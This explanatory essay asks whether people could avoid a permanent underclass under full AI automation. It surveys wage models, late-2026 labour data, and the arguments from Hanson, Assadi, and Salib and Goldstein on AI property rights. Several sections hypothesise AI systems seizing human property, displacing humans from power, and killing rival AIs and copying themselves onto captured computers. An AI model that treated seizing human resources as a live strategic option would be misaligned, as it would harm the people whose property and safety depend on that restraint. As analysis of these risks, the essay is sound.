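# Could people avoid becoming a permanent underclass if they could neither earn income nor steer events?

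## What the question assumes

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), a permanent underclass is a class of people who own little or nothing once machines do all the work, and who have no way to rise. Engineers in Silicon Valley made the term a catchphrase in 2025, about forty years after American writers on poverty had used it in a different sense. The newer usage rests on a forecast that AI systems and robots will do every job better and more cheaply than people, and that people will also lose most of their influence over events.

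Writers who take the forecast seriously disagree about how it would turn out. Some expect law, property rights and abundance to keep everyone comfortable. Others expect anyone without savings to live on charity, and a few expect even the owners of the machines to lose what they have. All of them are reasoning about both wages and power, which are easy to confuse.

### Earning and steering

Here, "people cannot earn" means that no one will pay a living wage for human work. A living wage covers at least the subsistence cost, which is the yearly cost of keeping a person alive and housed. People can therefore be unable to earn even if wages stay above zero. Suppose food and a room cost $10,000 a year, and software does a year's bookkeeping for $500. No employer has much reason to pay a human bookkeeper more than $500 for the same work, which is too little to live on.

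People cannot steer events when their votes, orders and ownership no longer determine what happens. A parliament might still vote and a board of directors might still meet, but both would approve whatever their AI systems proposed.

People can lose the ability to earn income without losing their influence over events, and the reverse is also possible. A retired teacher no longer earns anything from work but can still vote, and politicians worry about how pensioners vote. A machinist under a dictatorship earns a wage but has no say over the government, the factory or the war it supplies. Neither case exactly matches a fully automated society, because the teacher's pension depends on other people working and the dictator still needs the machinist's labor.

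If the whole population stopped earning but kept its political control, everyone would be in roughly the teacher's position. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, concluded that politics and law alone would then set everyone's income. If people also lost the power to steer events, they could no longer use politics and law to secure an income. It also matters who gains the power that most people lose. A small group of humans might keep command of the machines, in which case a billionaire and a bus driver would face quite different futures. If no human commands them, the billionaire may be no safer than the driver.

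### Machines, wages and owners

Full automation means that machines can do every economically valuable task better and more cheaply than people. Whether wages would vanish as a result is a separate, disputed question.

Capital means anything productive other than human labour, such as machines, AI systems, buildings, land and shares in firms. A person's starting capital is whatever capital they own when full automation arrives.

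Economists divide a country's income into a labour share, which people receive as wages, and a capital share, which goes to owners. A bakery that adds $100,000 of value in a year and pays its bakers $60,000 has a labour share of 60 percent. An ordinary oven is a complement to a baker because making bread takes both, so an owner who buys a second oven will probably want another baker. An oven that mixes, bakes and sells the bread by itself is a substitute for a baker. If every oven is like this, the owner can expand without hiring anyone, and the labour share can fall towards zero.

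A rentier lives on returns from property rather than on work. Someone with shares in a fund of several thousand companies, for example, collects dividends without making decisions at any of them. People could therefore lose control of events and still, in principle, own property that pays them an income.

They could lose those things through expropriation or redistribution. Expropriation means taking property from its owner without consent or fair payment. Redistribution means moving income or wealth from some people to others through taxes, transfers or grants of ownership. Most people would call a tax passed by an elected legislature redistribution, but a 90 percent wealth tax might seem like expropriation to a rentier with no vote.

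In AI research, alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its makers or users intend. It matters for property because AI systems might one day run the banks, land registries and police. Takeoff, another term from the field, is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A takeoff of thirty years would leave time for people to buy shares and governments to pass laws, but one of six months would leave very little time for either.

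### From the welfare debate to the catchphrase

The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal brought the word "underclass" into American debate in the early 1960s to describe people whom economic change had left unemployed, underemployed or unemployable. A review of his book in The New York Review of Books described a shrinking market for untrained labour, in which workers pushed out of the economy stayed out permanently.

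Myrdal was also one of 26 people who signed a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson in March 1964. The group, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), believed that computers joined to self-regulating machines would produce almost unlimited output with less and less human labour. Because Americans got their right to consume mainly through their jobs, it argued, displaced workers would be unable to buy this output. The committee saw a "permanent impoverished and jobless class" already forming "in the midst of potential abundance". It cited as evidence an unemployment rate of at least 5.5 percent throughout the early sixties, and durable machines that cost as little as a third of the annual wages of the worker they replaced.

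The end of work that the committee forecast did not come close to happening. The sociologist Christopher Jencks, in *What is the underclass-and is it growing?*, compared good years for the American economy and found that joblessness among men aged 25 to 54 rose slowly, from 5 percent of white men and 11 percent of nonwhite men in 1956 to 9 and 19 percent in 1988. This is a serious trend, and Jencks knew of no evidence that could settle what had caused it.

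The meaning of the word had also changed by the 1980s. Jencks credits the journalist Ken Auletta with popularizing it in three 1981 magazine articles about chronically jobless men, long-term welfare mothers, street criminals, alcoholics and others on the streets of New York. Social scientists then had to work out what these people had in common, and produced nearly a dozen definitions. Jencks kept three. The economic underclass could not get or keep a steady job, the moral underclass disregarded norms such as obeying the law and marrying before having children, and the educational underclass lacked the skills to pass as working class. Lasting poverty alone did not make someone a member. Jencks points out that nobody counted elderly widows, however poor they were.

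The phrase "permanent underclass" was in print by 1985, when Crisis Magazine's *Empowering the Urban Underclass* applied it to a mostly Black population in its third and fourth generation on welfare. Conservatives such as Charles Murray blamed the welfare system for trapping people. Interest in the subject faded after the welfare reforms of the 1990s.

The AI version developed in essays from 2024 and 2025. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, cites its inspirations as articles by Rudolf Laine, by Bear, and by the economist Philip Trammell with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A revised version of Laine's essay became part of a longer series, *The Intelligence Curse*. The idea also became a joke in San Francisco, where, according to City Journal's *The Permanent Underclass Is Already Here*, people told each other "You have [blank] months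 to escape the permanent underclass", and filled the blank with their own guess at when AI would automate almost all work.

People soon began to take the joke seriously. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned in an essay of an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass". The journalist Jasmine Sun wrote about the subject in the New York Times on 30 April, after interviewing more than fifty researchers, economists and policy people. In a passage that also appears in jasmi.news' *notes on AI, labor, and China*, Sun wrote that most economists and AI experts do not expect the extreme scenario, but that most of Sun's acquaintances in the industry think the median person is in deep trouble. By June Senator Elizabeth Warren was promising to prevent a permanent underclass with a wealth tax and a tax on data centres. According to Pulsar's *Am I part of the Permanent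 Underclass now?*, Warren's post drew more engagement than any other that used the phrase as a warning, though the prediction market Polymarket spread the message more than Warren's own account did.

A week after Sun's essay, City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* (2026) called Silicon Valley's choice of word probably a coincidence, and doubted Sun's remark that "underclass" first described factory workers left behind by automation. Documents from the 1960s support Sun's account. Myrdal's underclass were people the economy no longer needed, and the 1964 memorandum blamed machines. Even if the choice of word was a coincidence, Silicon Valley's use of it is closer to that original meaning than to its meaning in the later welfare debate.

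### What "underclass" and "permanent" can mean

People who use the phrase today may have any of three conditions in mind.

"Permanent underclass" could mean three things. The first is absolute poverty, which is having too little food, shelter or medicine, regardless of what others have. The second is relative poverty with no mobility, in which people may live decently but have far less than the owners of capital and cannot move up. The third is the loss of political voice, which could happen to people who are quite well off.

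Absolute poverty can end while relative poverty remains. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Suppose one resident of a town of 100 people receives half of all income and the other 99 split the rest equally. In a simple case like this, the coefficient is the top group's share of income minus its share of the population, so 0.50 minus 0.01, or 0.49. If every income in town were multiplied by a hundred, nobody would be hungry, but the coefficient would still be 0.49.

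Much of the worry in Silicon Valley concerns relative position. According to Alexander, the meme exploits well-off people's fear that they are merely comfortable and not on course to be oligarchs. *Is AI contributing to the emergence of a new "social class"?*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, is about a much less privileged group. It says the underclass could include people with jobs if they are poorly paid, lack assets, have insecure work and cannot move up. Al Bayan also found no general jump in US unemployment or layoffs up to early August 2026 that could be clearly traced to AI.

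"Permanent" adds a claim about how long the condition lasts. In Al Bayan's account, a worker who loses a job joins a permanent underclass only when the loss passes to the children, because the family can no longer pay for schooling, health care, housing and the right connections. Full automation would make the condition permanent more directly. Most people who start with nothing and end up with property get there by saving from their wages. Without wages, they would have no savings to invest, so even a high rate of return wouldn't help them.

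A comfortable outcome, by contrast, is a future in which people who can neither earn income nor steer events stay alive, keep their legal protection and have a good material standard of living. This rules out absolute poverty but not enormous inequality, and the question already assumes the loss of political voice. A person could therefore live in a pleasant house on a generous stipend and still belong to the permanent underclass, owning nothing and having no way to rise. Optimists and pessimists disagree partly about whether that life counts as a good result.

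### Four possible outcomes

If people can neither earn income nor steer events, how they live depends mostly on whether they own capital and whether anyone still upholds their ownership. Much of the Silicon Valley advice to get rich quickly assumes that someone will. The blogger Fernando Borretti questions that assumption in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, arguing that shares in Anthropic or OpenAI will save nobody, not even billionaires, because machines will displace every human from power.

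| | Owns capital | Owns little or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Property rights hold | Lives as a rentier. Writers who trust in law and property expect this, and so do those who think that owners will prosper while everyone else is stuck. | Lives on public transfers or private gifts, if there are any. Writers who fear a permanent underclass expect people here to be stuck for good; writers who trust in abundance expect a small share to be plenty. |
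| Property rights fail | Loses the capital. This is the view that owners would be dispossessed too, as in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*. | Has nothing to lose and no claim that anyone will enforce. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* puts owners and non-owners in the same position here. |

People who cannot steer events cannot choose the row. Whoever or whatever does steer will decide whether to honour titles to land and shares, and the case for a comfortable outcome depends heavily on why such a power would do so. The column is easier to change, at least before full automation arrives. A government could move people from the right-hand column to the left by giving every citizen a block of shares, though the shares would be worthless if property rights later failed.

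Writers who expect people to keep earning income reject the table's premise. They think a person who starts with nothing can still earn a wage, save part of it and buy capital without relying on gifts.

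## The view that people will go on earning

Forecasts that machines will end paid work have a poor record. In 1810, 81 percent of Americans worked in agriculture, and 200 years later only 1 percent did. The technology analyst Ben Thompson uses these figures in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* to argue that displaced workers move into much better-paid jobs that nobody could have imagined. City Journal argues that this happens because people's wants are infinite, so labour freed by automation can always be put to another use. The median American also earned about 50 percent more in 2022 than in 1974 after inflation, according to the economics writer Noah Smith in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*.

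But a farmhand who lost a job to a tractor could still do thousands of things that a tractor could not. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) points out that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace people in all work, would also take over any new tasks that appeared. Infinite wants mean that there will always be more work to do, but employers might not hire people to do it. The case for continued earning has to hold even if machines are better at everything, and Smith thinks it can.

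### Comparative advantage and the price of an AI hour

Smith's argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that each producer should specialize in whatever it can produce by giving up the least other output. Everyone has a comparative advantage in something, even a person who is worse than a machine at every task.

Suppose that in one hour an AI-run robot can either write 100 reports or mow 10 lawns, while a person can write one report or mow one lawn. If the robot spends an hour mowing, the economy loses 100 reports. If a person mows the same 10 lawns over 10 hours, the economy loses only the 10 reports the person would have written. Leaving the lawns to the person yields 90 extra reports, even though the robot mows ten times as fast.

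The person's wage, however, depends on what a robot hour costs. If scarce computing power makes it cost $100, nobody will pay a person more than $100 for ten hours of mowing, which caps the wage at $10 an hour. If a robot hour costs ten cents, the cap is one cent an hour, or about $20 for a year of full-time work. Specialization yields the same 90 extra reports in both cases. Comparative advantage guarantees gains from trade, but not a living wage. As Barnett says, there is always a job for someone who will accept an arbitrarily low wage. *Why I'm worried about job loss*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the principle also doesn't establish how many jobs there will be or who will collect the gains.

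The argument depends on whether an hour of AI work will stay expensive. Smith thinks it could, because AI needs computing power, or compute, and people don't. In Smith's example, a unit of compute produces $1,000 of value in a one-hour doctor's appointment, where a human doctor produces only $200, but it would produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer. Using it for the appointment would waste $1,000, so the human doctor keeps the job. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* makes the same point about radiologists. It argues that people are limited by time and AI by compute, and that these limits differ enough to keep people employed.

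One objection is that the supply of compute keeps growing. Once AI has done all the $2,000 engineering, the best remaining use for the next unit of compute might be a $500 job. If one AI appointment is worth five human ones, an hour of the human doctor's time is then worth at most $100. Smith answers that a richer society will keep finding more valuable uses for AI, so the cost of diverting it to lesser tasks will rise without limit. This is possible, but comparative advantage alone does not imply it.

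Smith is more worried about resources that people and AI both need. Horses never lost their comparative advantage in pulling things, but city land and their keepers' time became more valuable in other uses. Something similar could happen to people if the owners of AI bid up the price of energy until others could not afford fuel or food. Smith doubts that this will happen, partly because the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have barely changed, which suggests that something other than energy limits the supply of compute. If it did, Smith expects governments to tax AI owners or restrict data centres, but people who could no longer steer events could not make a government do either.

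### Work in which customers want a person

The limit on wages disappears if customers do not see the machine's work as a substitute for a person's. Ben Thompson expects this to be common, because "humans want humans". He thinks people will prefer human lovers to robots, and that courtship will support an economy of its own because mass-produced perfection doesn't impress a partner. He also expects AI art to make human art more valuable. There is little evidence so far, though around the start of 2026 Sora, OpenAI's app for AI-generated video, ranked 59th in Apple's App Store, behind at least ten social apps full of human posts.

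Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, is less sure that people would keep this preference if machines were good enough. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a tireless AI matched the best therapists, knew the patient perfectly and was available at any hour. His doubt is harder to apply to sport. In a reply titled *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) argue that compute could hardly replace athletes, because human struggle is much of what spectators pay for.

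Demand of this kind could support a whole population even if it were a small part of the economy. If the owners of capital in a country with 100 million workers received $100 trillion a year and spent 5 percent of it on things that only people can provide, workers would receive $5 trillion, or an average of $50,000 each. Labour's share of income would still be only about 5 percent.

Whatever people earn on average, a few stars could collect most of the money, because spectators mostly want to watch the best athletes and a podcast can reach a million more listeners at no extra cost. Hairdressing and nursing would spread the money more widely, because each worker can serve only a few people a day. But these are also jobs in which customers or patients might come to prefer a machine.

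### Labour as the scarce ingredient

People could also keep earning if machines could never do some essential task. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers an economy that needs both cognitive and physical work, and in which robots can never do one vital physical task. It combines the two kinds of work in the standard Cobb-Douglas form, where a 1 percent increase in either one raises output by a fixed fraction of a percent. Labour then keeps a fixed share of income forever. If that share is 30 percent and the economy grows a hundredfold with the same number of workers, wages grow a hundredfold too.

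*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) reaches a similar result with a model that ranks tasks by complexity. If enough complex tasks always remain for people, wages may rise forever. If the complexity of the tasks people can do has a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. They can fall sooner if automation outpaces capital accumulation. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies checking AI's work as the lasting bottleneck. Its model predicts that without enough human verification, the economy would fill up with output that looks useful but isn't.

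Past data give this view some support. In Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht notes that most studies find firms do not easily replace workers with equipment. He argues that even if AI makes this much easier, capital's share of income might rise to 60 or 70 percent and stop there. But the equipment in those studies generally needed someone to run it. All of these arguments assume that people keep some role machines cannot fully take over, and under full automation no such role exists. An AI that does every job better and more cheaply than a person would presumably also be better and cheaper at checking work.

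### How wages could fall below subsistence

Barnett works out what could happen if nothing of that kind remains. The starting point is a production function, a formula for how much an economy makes from its inputs:

Y = A × L^a × K^b

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour and K is capital. The exponents a and b, both between 0 and 1, set how strongly output responds to each input. In a competitive market the wage equals the marginal product of labour, which is the extra output from one more worker:

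wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b

Because a is less than 1, the exponent on L is negative, and the wage falls as labour increases. AI that can do any job adds to labour. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) represents this by replacing L with L + M, where M stands for machines. A million digital bookkeepers affect a human bookkeeper's pay much as a million more human ones would if nobody built more offices.

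If a and b are both one half, and AI multiplies the workforce by 100 while factories, roads and other conventional capital stay the same, the wage falls to a tenth of what it was. A $50,000 salary becomes $5,000, which is below a subsistence cost of $10,000. Barnett thinks it is plausible that the workforce would outgrow conventional capital in this way, because the world's supply of compute doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would take an enormous effort.

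AI workers could offset this fall in wages in two ways. They could build factories and roads, and a hundredfold increase in capital (K) would restore the old wage. They could also do research, and a tenfold increase in technology (A) would restore it without new capital. Technology grew faster than population after the Industrial Revolution, and wages rose. Barnett finds it plausible that this would happen again for many years after AGI arrives.

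The long run looks worse because some inputs, such as land, do not grow with investment. Suppose labour and capital each have an exponent of 0.4 in the production function, and land has an exponent of 0.2. If labour and capital both grow a hundredfold on the same land, the wage falls by about 60 percent, from $50,000 to roughly $20,000. Another hundredfold increase takes it to about $8,000. To keep the wage from falling, technology would have to improve by a factor of about 2.5 at each step, and it cannot do so forever. Barnett calculates that productivity growth of just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

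In preindustrial economies, wages could not stay below subsistence because workers starved, and the resulting shortage of labor pushed wages back up. AI workers need only energy and hardware, so their numbers could keep growing even after wages fell below what a human needs to eat. They would also compete with humans for farmland. Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. The formula shows how that could happen but does not produce those odds, which depend on how soon technology stops making up for the shortage of land and energy.

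### Restrepo's model of work after full automation

Restrepo reaches a more hopeful conclusion about wages while accepting that compute can do all work. In this model, people or computers can do each of the economy's many kinds of work. Replacing an hour of a given person's work takes a fixed amount of compute, which may be small for a clerk and huge for a surgeon. Total compute grows without limit.

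Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. Producing energy and food are likely bottlenecks, while hospitality and live performance are probably supplementary. Machines eventually enter all bottleneck work. If only people did it, the fixed number of workers would hold back the rest of the economy, and their wages would rise until it was worth using compute to do the work. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only because it pays too little to justify the compute.

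After that, human labour and compute add together. A worker who saves the economy some compute earns what that compute costs, and workers in supplementary jobs earn less than the cost of replacing them. This is the same limit as in the lawn-mowing example. Restrepo's model also fills a gap in Smith's argument by showing where the price of compute ends up. The price falls as compute becomes abundant and settles above zero, whereas Smith expects it to rise without limit. In an extended version where AI also does scientific research, the formula for output implies that wages would rise with technology, though more slowly than the economy as a whole.

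Restrepo then proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If they did, a group of workers could withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce, which would be worth more than their current pay. Total output would rise, which is impossible if markets already use every worker efficiently. Even so, the labour share goes to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations a second and that the world's computers could eventually perform 10^54. Ten billion brains would then supply about one part in 10^26 of the total computing power.

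If this result held in the real world, it would be the best available reason to expect a living wage, at least on average. But the proof assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce resources. People in a zone without AI would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them, which is the problem Barnett describes. Restrepo replies that AI would help to expand the supply of both. Even if it did not, he argues, the total of wages and returns to land would still rise, and "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But a tenant who owns no land would receive only the wages, which could fall even as the total rose.

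Thompson and colleagues object that Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no automation, so workers could still end up worse off than they are now, under partial automation. They also doubt that workers would keep receiving the full value of what they add if the shareholders of AI firms gained overwhelming political power.

Individual workers could lose heavily even if total wages held up. Restrepo finds that when a shortage of compute limits the pace of automation, total wages rise steadily and workers move gradually out of automated tasks. When compute is plentiful and the pace depends on new AI abilities, pay moves in jumps. People whose skills machines cannot yet copy earn a large premium, then lose it abruptly once machines take over their last task.

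### Jobs, wages and the labour share in late 2026

So far, mass unemployment has not arrived in the United States. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, but unemployment fell to 4.0 percent, the lowest rate since January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Unemployment fell partly because fewer people are looking for work. Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) reports that the labour force shrank by a million over the year. Retirements and a crackdown on immigration have both reduced it. Employers still had 7.7 million openings in October, or 1.09 for every unemployed person, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%*. But young Americans were finding it very hard to get hired.

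Pay is less reassuring. Rainey notes that hourly wages rose 3 percent over the year to November, while prices rose 3.7 percent. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that a broader official measure of hourly compensation rose 1.0 percent after inflation over the year to the third quarter, while productivity rose 2.1 percent. It also gives the labour share of output as 53.0 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

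AI cannot be the main cause of the whole decline in labour's share of income. The official labour share was 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026). On another measure, workers' pay and benefits peaked at about 58 percent of national income in 1970 and fell to 49.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy* lists globalization, weaker unions, lower taxes on capital and the rise of a few very profitable firms among the causes. Part of the drop exists only in the statistics, which count the earnings of many law and hedge fund partners as profit.

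The fall has been especially steep in the past several years, though, and the economist Loukas Karabarbounis says in the same article that AI could already be contributing. It can do so without putting anyone out of work, since a computer science graduate who settles for a lower-paid job still counts as employed. Research by David Autor and Neil Thompson, which Al Bayan describes, suggests the effects would be uneven because automation can raise a worker's pay when it takes over the tasks that need little expertise, and lower it when it takes over the ones that need a lot.

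None of this can settle what would happen under full automation, because the rival theories predict much the same thing for 2026. Smith expects plentiful jobs, Barnett thinks wages could hold up for years after AGI arrives, and on Restrepo's gradual path total wages rise while the labour share falls. Even the jobs that AI is creating are ambiguous evidence. Investment in AI helped factories add 13,000 workers in November and construction firms add 8,000. AI creates demand for human labour when people have to build its data centres, but it would stop doing so if robots could build them. The price of an hour of AI work, compared with the price of food and rent, would be a better guide than the unemployment rate.

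### What continued earning would require

At a subsistence cost of $10,000 a year, a person who works 2,000 hours needs at least $5 an hour. If AI does in one hour what takes that person ten, an hour of AI must cost at least $50 for the person to earn that wage. If AI is a hundred times as fast, it must cost at least $500. Cheaper AI would do no harm if it made food and housing proportionally cheaper, but both need land and energy, which data centres also need. Wages that depend on the price of compute will therefore cover subsistence only while compute is scarce for reasons other than a shortage of land and energy, such as the difficulty of making chips, or while somebody reserves enough land and energy for people.

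Wages could still keep pace with the economy if customers kept spending a steady share of their income on human work and spread that spending over many workers instead of a few stars. Wages could also keep pace if machines never became able to do some essential task.

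## The view that law and property would still protect people who produce nothing

If wages no longer cover the cost of living, people can still live on what they own, as long as nobody takes it from them. Retired people already do this. A retired teacher who owns a flat and shares in an index fund produces nothing and could not defend this property by force, yet younger and stronger people don't take it. Some writers think people's property could remain safe even if machines were the stronger party.

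### Choosing a country to retire in

The economist Robin Hanson made the case in *Prefer Law To Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He had just been to a workshop where two dozen experts mostly agreed that it was very important for future robots to have the right values. Hanson thought they had overlooked something more important. People who had to emigrate, he argued, would want a country where their skills paid well, good things were cheap, and theft and violence were kept in check. They would hardly choose one by how its residents answer survey questions about values.

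Hanson compares people living among vastly more capable robots to someone choosing a country to retire in, who cares less about the job market. He thinks they would have little to sell, so they would mostly need neighbours who obeyed the law, whether or not those neighbours loved them. He expects such a world to be so rich that people's "retirement income" would buy them a comfortable place in it, though not a central one. *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a later post on Overcoming Bias, adds that interest rates have long been high and typical wages are far above subsistence, so modest savings could support many descendants if property stayed secure.

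However, retirees can leave a country that starts seizing pensions, while people in a fully automated world might have nowhere else to go. They would also need savings to live on, so the argument doesn't apply to people who own nothing.

To address the danger of seizure, Hanson adds the condition that robots use the same law among themselves as they use with people. They would then have their own reasons to keep it working. Overcoming Bias' *Let’s Not Kill All The Lawyers* illustrates this with a passage from a 1994 essay by Hanson. Short people could in principle band together tonight and kill all the tall people. They don't, partly because blond people might be killed next week, and no one knows where the killing would end.

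Commenters on Overcoming Bias objected that massacres are not rare. One estimated that governments' attacks on citizens may have killed 250 million people in the twentieth century, but thought the record still supported Hanson because any given person was much more likely to die of illness. Another pointed out that a single extermination would be enough. A low average risk is much less reassuring for a whole species over centuries than for one person over one lifetime.

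### Why AIs might fear being next

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, develops Hanson's idea into a full argument. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs, and published the essay around the start of 2026. The argument relies on focal points, which are outcomes that people settle on because each expects the others to. French drivers, for example, keep to the right because other drivers do. Assadi thinks secure property works the same way and doesn't require affection, shared values, equal strength or even trade.

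If a coalition of AIs took everything that humans own, each AI would have reason to fear that its own property might be taken next. Owners who expect to lose their property stop working and investing, so even an AI that was sure of keeping its own would find less to buy. AIs that own property would therefore be better off leaving human property alone, even if they could easily take it and the humans lived entirely off what they owned. An AI that owns nothing doesn't have this reason for restraint, which is why Assadi wants to let AIs earn wages, make contracts and hold land, shares and bonds once they have goals that persist over time.

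An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Human rentiers own 9 units of wealth, and three kinds of AI (weak, medium and strong) own 30 each. Any two kinds could overpower the humans, and if all three take part, each kind gains 3 units. But the seizure frightens everyone, so investment falls and all property loses 10 percent of its value. The medium AIs also now see a 10 percent chance that others will take everything they own. The table shows what the medium AIs can expect to end up with.

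| | The other AIs respect property | The other AIs seize human property |
|---|---|---|
| The medium AIs respect property | 30 | 24.3 |
| The medium AIs try to seize human property | 15, because the others enforce the law and take half as a penalty | 26.7 |

The medium AIs do best by doing whatever the other AIs do, whether that is respecting property or seizing it. Either pattern can last once it starts, but the AIs are richer when everyone respects property, so they have good reason to keep respecting it if they start out that way. This reason applies even to strong AIs that are certain nobody could ever take their own property. If they joined in a seizure, the fall in investment alone would leave them with 29.7, slightly less than the 30 they started with.

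This protection depends on the AIs fearing that their own property could be seized next. Seizing human property raises each AI's holdings by a tenth, from 30 to 33, so the AIs gain unless the expected losses afterwards exceed about 9 percent of the new total. If they regarded humans as a special case and none of them feared being next, each would keep all 33.

The podcaster Daniel Filan, in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, doubted that useful AIs would worry about being expropriated, since they could agree to take property only from owners who produce nothing. Assadi replied that better models would eventually replace the weaker AIs, leaving them with savings and no job, like the humans. They would then regret having helped set a precedent for taking property from the unproductive. He added that an AI that could never become obsolete would still have to deal with the others, which might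 refuse to work for the same wages. Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could kill the strikers and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi answered that computers are easier to wreck than land, so the strikers could leave nothing worth capturing.

The reply about obsolescence is the best part of the argument, because it gives AIs a reason to protect idle owners in particular. But it requires AI to keep improving long after it has overtaken people, and old AIs to retire with their savings instead of upgrading themselves. Assadi asks why people could not keep upgrading too if AIs can, but Filan expects upgrading to be much easier for minds that engineers designed to be upgradable.

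This argument doesn't depend on AIs sharing a human instinct for ownership, and Assadi doubts that humans have one. Hunter-gatherer bands typically make a successful hunter share the kill, and they punish refusal with ridicule, ostracism and sometimes murder. This supports Assadi's argument because it suggests that modern property comes from coordination and not from human nature, but it also shows that a group can coordinate on a very different rule.

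Assadi also expects that paying AIs wages would give companies a commercial reason to make their AIs well disposed, since a company could recover its training costs only if its AIs chose to hand over some of their pay. He conceded to Filan that if companies could guarantee that AIs would stay well disposed forever, the proposal would be pointless. He sees property rights as protection for later, when AIs' values may have drifted from what their makers intended.

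### Peace that depends on trade

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein also want AIs to own property, but their reason would no longer apply once people had nothing to sell. Their paper, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, models humans and AIs as two players, each of which can attack the other or leave it alone. If both hold back, each gets 3,000. A player that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000 and leaves the other with nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so they fight, although both would prefer peace.

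The rights to own property, make contracts and sue would let the two sides trade. In the model, each exchange earns both of them 3 units. A side that attacks gains 5,000 units once but ends the trading, while a side that keeps trading earns more than that after 1,667 exchanges. Peace then becomes the better choice for each side if it expects the other to choose peace too.

This calculation ignores impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that allowing for it would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed, but that is true only if the players are extremely patient. If each exchange is worth 0.1 percent less to them than the one before, the total value cannot exceed 3,000, however long they trade. The numbers are only illustrative, but future trade will deter an attack only if it is worth enough today.

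Salib and Goldstein also accept that their scheme fails if human labour loses all its value, because AIs would then do best to seize human resources. They hope that comparative advantage will delay this, and cite Noah Smith's argument about the scarcity of computing power. But cooperation in their model requires a game with no known last round, so AIs that foresaw the end of human usefulness might seize those resources before it arrived.

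Assadi considers the world after that day. His argument relies on what AIs would lose in their dealings with each other, so it doesn't depend on people having anything to sell. It does require more than one AI, because a single AI would have no such dealings to lose. Salib and Goldstein, by contrast, can treat all AIs as one player.

### Five cases from history

Assadi's first example is Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states have enough votes to strip Alaskans of their rights by constitutional amendment, and could easily win a war against them. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because seizing that wealth would destroy trust in property everywhere. But Alaskans also work, vote, own guns and have relatives in other states, so it is hard to tell which of these things protects them. The example is best treated as a hypothetical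 and not as evidence, which is how Assadi described it to Filan.

War Communism is evidence that seizing property damages an economy. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalized industry without compensation, requisitioned crops from peasants and abolished private trade. By Assadi's figures, industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent, and Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 percent of their people. Two wars caused some of the damage, but Lenin gave up the policy within a few years, which suggests that it also caused much of the damage.

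The episode is strong evidence against abolishing property in general, but weaker evidence against taking property from people who don't work. The Bolsheviks took grain from the peasants who grew it, and a peasant who expects to lose the crop will plant less. Human rentiers in an automated economy would not be producing anything, so taking their property would reduce output only if it made the AIs afraid for themselves.

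Conquerors often take less than they could. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule, and Hyderabad's rulers lost theirs only in 1948, after the British had left. Assadi also mentions the Aztec royal family, who became Spanish nobles, and an adviser who talked the Mongols out of killing the Chinese and turning their country into pasture. But the Aztec royals made Mexico easier to govern, and the adviser argued that living Chinese farmers would pay taxes. People who produce nothing and govern nobody could offer neither benefit.

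The Cherokee removal fits the theory less well. According to Assadi, Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming, which might require a tenth of their land, and to sell the rest, partly under coercion. The Cherokees adopted the farming methods and a government similar to the American one. White settlers invaded their land anyway, and Andrew Jackson's administration broke the treaties and sent the Cherokees to Oklahoma. Assadi argues that this was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because tribes farther west learned not to trust American promises, which made the Indian Wars more costly.

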